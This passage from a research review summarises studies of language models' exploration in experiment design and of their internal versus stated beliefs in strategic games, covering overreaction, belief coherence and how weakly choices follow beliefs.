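The language models chose experiments whose results were less uncertain than those chosen by any of the statistical methods that take uncertainty into account. Models that reasoned before answering mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning texts, yet they covered less of the search space than a simple method that changes one feature of the best result so far. When they stated a stronger intention to explore, the experiments they chose were no rarer or more novel and covered only slightly more new ground. Akke and colleagues attribute the limited exploration to the prompt, because the models tended to choose experiments similar to those already listed there. Removing this history restored exploration,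 but it also removed the data the model is supposed to learn from. A tool that supplied a statistical model's uncertainty estimates helped only partly.

Akke and colleagues also used a version of the martingale test to measure whether the models reacted too strongly to new results. If a model's high beliefs tend to fall and its low ones tend to rise, it is overreacting. Measurement noise produces the same pattern, since a belief measured too high will usually appear to fall next time. After a correction for this noise, all five models still overreacted, most of all to the first batch. Another language model estimated the beliefs from the reasoning texts, so they are rough, but they agreed fairly well with the experiments chosen (a correlation of 0.76).

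Prior knowledge saved the models about one batch of experiments on average, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no benefit. It could also do harm, as in one dataset where GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the chemical component that gave the best results. Like the agent that never tries arm 1, a model that avoids an option gets no data that could change its estimate of that option.

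### Beliefs and choices in strategic games

In games against another player, the latent variable is often the opponent's strategy or hidden cards. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tests Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (32 billion) and gpt-oss (20 billion) on repeated two-choice games, a poker variant and a word game with a hidden impostor. The researchers trained linear maps to predict the latent variable from each model's activations, and call these predictions the model's internal beliefs. In four of five comparisons, the internal beliefs were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs.

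The coherence of these internal beliefs, measured by the same correlation as in Imran and colleagues' tests, fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-choice games and by turn 3 of the other two games. In the two-choice games, Llama's updates were about the right size at first but later too small. Akke and colleagues found the opposite, overreaction, though their models also reacted most strongly at the beginning. Llama's activations also gave the opponent's first and latest moves more prominence than those in between, so an opponent might gain by cheating mid-game.

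The models' choices depended only weakly on their beliefs. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different opponent, choices in the two-choice games moved towards those appropriate for that opponent about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in the poker game, the rate was close to chance.

Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play in the two-choice games. If it had always chosen the best response to its own internal belief, it would have recovered 96% of the rest. These games isolate the step from belief to action, because the model sees the opponent's move whatever it plays and so gains nothing by exploring. The prompt asked for a single letter and no reasoning, so the results may understate what the models could do if they could reason first.

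Writing the internal beliefs into the prompt strongly affected the models' choices but did not consistently raise their payoffs. A simple calculation of the best response to the same beliefs would have done better in about 95% of games. Storing an agent's beliefs outside the language model may therefore help little unless a separate planner also chooses the actions.
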